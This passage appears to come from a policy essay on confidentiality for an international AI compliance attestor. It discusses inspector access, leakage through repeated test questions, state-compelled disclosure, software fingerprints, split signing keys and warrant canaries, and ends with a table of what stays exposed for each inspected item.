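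If A can't get below half, it should accept the veto, because a leak is permanent and a locked file is usually only a nuisance. C still has its original logs, and A has the fingerprints to check them against. China could use the veto to hide evidence against C, but the agreement could let U treat a blocked file as evidence of a breach.

### What an order can still get

Nobody can erase what an inspector remembers. Harack and colleagues suggest banning inspectors from working for any state or major AI company for some years or, in extreme cases, keeping them in isolated facilities, which they think would be unworkable in most situations. A ban on later jobs would do little to protect against a subpoena, so A should still limit what each inspector sees.

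Even a yes or no reveals something. If A announces that C's model failed a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, every intelligence service learns that C has a model that does. Repeated answers reveal more. Suppose C's limit is 10²⁶ operations, and U can ask whether C's largest training run was below any number U chooses. U first asks whether the run was below half the limit, then halves the remaining range with each question. After ten answers, U knows the size of the run to within about 10²³ operations. U and C should therefore fix the questions before the inspection and limit how often A repeats them. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of results could leak algorithms.

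A state could also order A to change its system to copy the next batch of files. In 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped it after finding another way in, so no appeals court decided whether it was lawful. China's broad duties to assist security agencies could plausibly cover such a change.

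Software fingerprints are the best defence. If U and C check the fingerprint themselves before every upload, they will see that an altered program doesn't match and withhold their data, without A having to warn them. But this only works if they can rebuild the approved program from its source code and get an identical result, which was not fully possible in the Gemini pilot. Fingerprints also don't protect against the state ordering an inspector to memorise something on the next visit.

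### When the state wants a lie

A state may care more about the attestor's finding than about the secrets of the developer being inspected. Leaking those secrets does the developer lasting harm. A false finding that the developer complied harms the party relying on it, but that party can recover some of its position if it discovers the lie in time.

The two dangers require different defences. Deleting files protects C's secrets but destroys the evidence that could expose a false finding. Fingerprints help with both, because a second inspector could ask C for the same logs and check them again.

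A should also split its signing key among several holders, so that no state can take the whole key from one office, as the FBI took Lavabit's keys. The holders can each produce part of a signature without reassembling the key. Requiring many of them to sign has little downside if each finding expires after a few months and U treats a missing finding as a warning. A government that withheld its shares to block a finding about its own developer would only leave that developer uncleared. It could also stall a finding that cleared its rival, but leaving the agreement would be a simpler way to wreck it.

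Splitting the key doesn't guarantee that the holders sign true findings. If officials made A's inspector skip the suspicious logs, honest holders would unknowingly sign a false finding. They should demand the test results from the shared machine, or a second inspector's agreement, before they sign.

### Notices that disappear

A warrant canary is a regular public statement that an organization has received no secret orders. If it receives one, it stops publishing the statement, and its customers can infer why. A could sign a statement every week, and C could stop sending files as soon as A missed one.

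Sherer and colleagues suggested that companies might require their cloud providers to publish such statements about CLOUD Act warrants. They thought a provider probably could not tell the data's owner about a warrant directly, and that a canary might be its only way to give notice.

In the US, the legal argument for canaries is that the government can forbid A to speak but generally can't force it to lie. US courts don't appear to have settled whether that argument works, and a judge might treat taking down the notice as disclosing the order. The argument is weakest for intelligence demands, because companies can report those only in broad ranges that hide whether they have received any, and a canary would reveal it. A should get legal advice before it publishes its first notice, because the risk comes from stopping later.

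A canary is also ambiguous. When Reddit dropped one from its yearly report in 2016, users could only guess what had happened. A's own canary covers only orders that A knows about. A big cloud company receives so many orders that it would have to remove a general canary at once, while a canary about A alone would look very much like a forbidden warning.

A canary from a Beijing attestor would be much less useful. There is no well-known test of one under Chinese law, but letting the notice lapse would reveal the demand just as an email to U would, and whoever let it lapse could face detention for leaking a secret. Officials could also order A to keep publishing the notice. A director in Geneva could publish it instead, but the staff in Beijing would still have to signal to the director somehow that a demand had arrived. U should ignore such a canary, because its continued appearance would not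 be good evidence that A had received no demand.

A state that had A's signing key could keep the canary going by itself, which is another reason to split the key.

### What is left of the five items

| Item | What A can do | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Read them in the developer's office and keep only fingerprints | What inspectors remember, and anything A copied for a re-run |
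| Code samples | Re-run them inside the shared data centre, then erase them | The machines, if the host state seizes them or the chips have flaws |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Grade them inside the machine and release a pass or fail | The verdict itself |
| Correspondence with staff | Record no names and delete notes quickly | Inspectors' memories, and suppliers' records of who contacted A |
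| Signing key | Split it among independent holders | Enough holders within one state's reach, or a rigged test |

These designs protect the code best. A can check the code without any person reading it, and once the machines have erased it, an order to A would produce nothing useful. The designs protect the logs almost as well, although today a person would probably still have to read them.

They give the least protection to an employee who reports that C's logs are false. Someone at A has to listen to the employee and judge whether they are telling the truth, which no enclave can do yet. A could record only that "a member of staff disputes the logs of 3 May", but if four people worked on those logs, that record would give C's government a short list of suspects.
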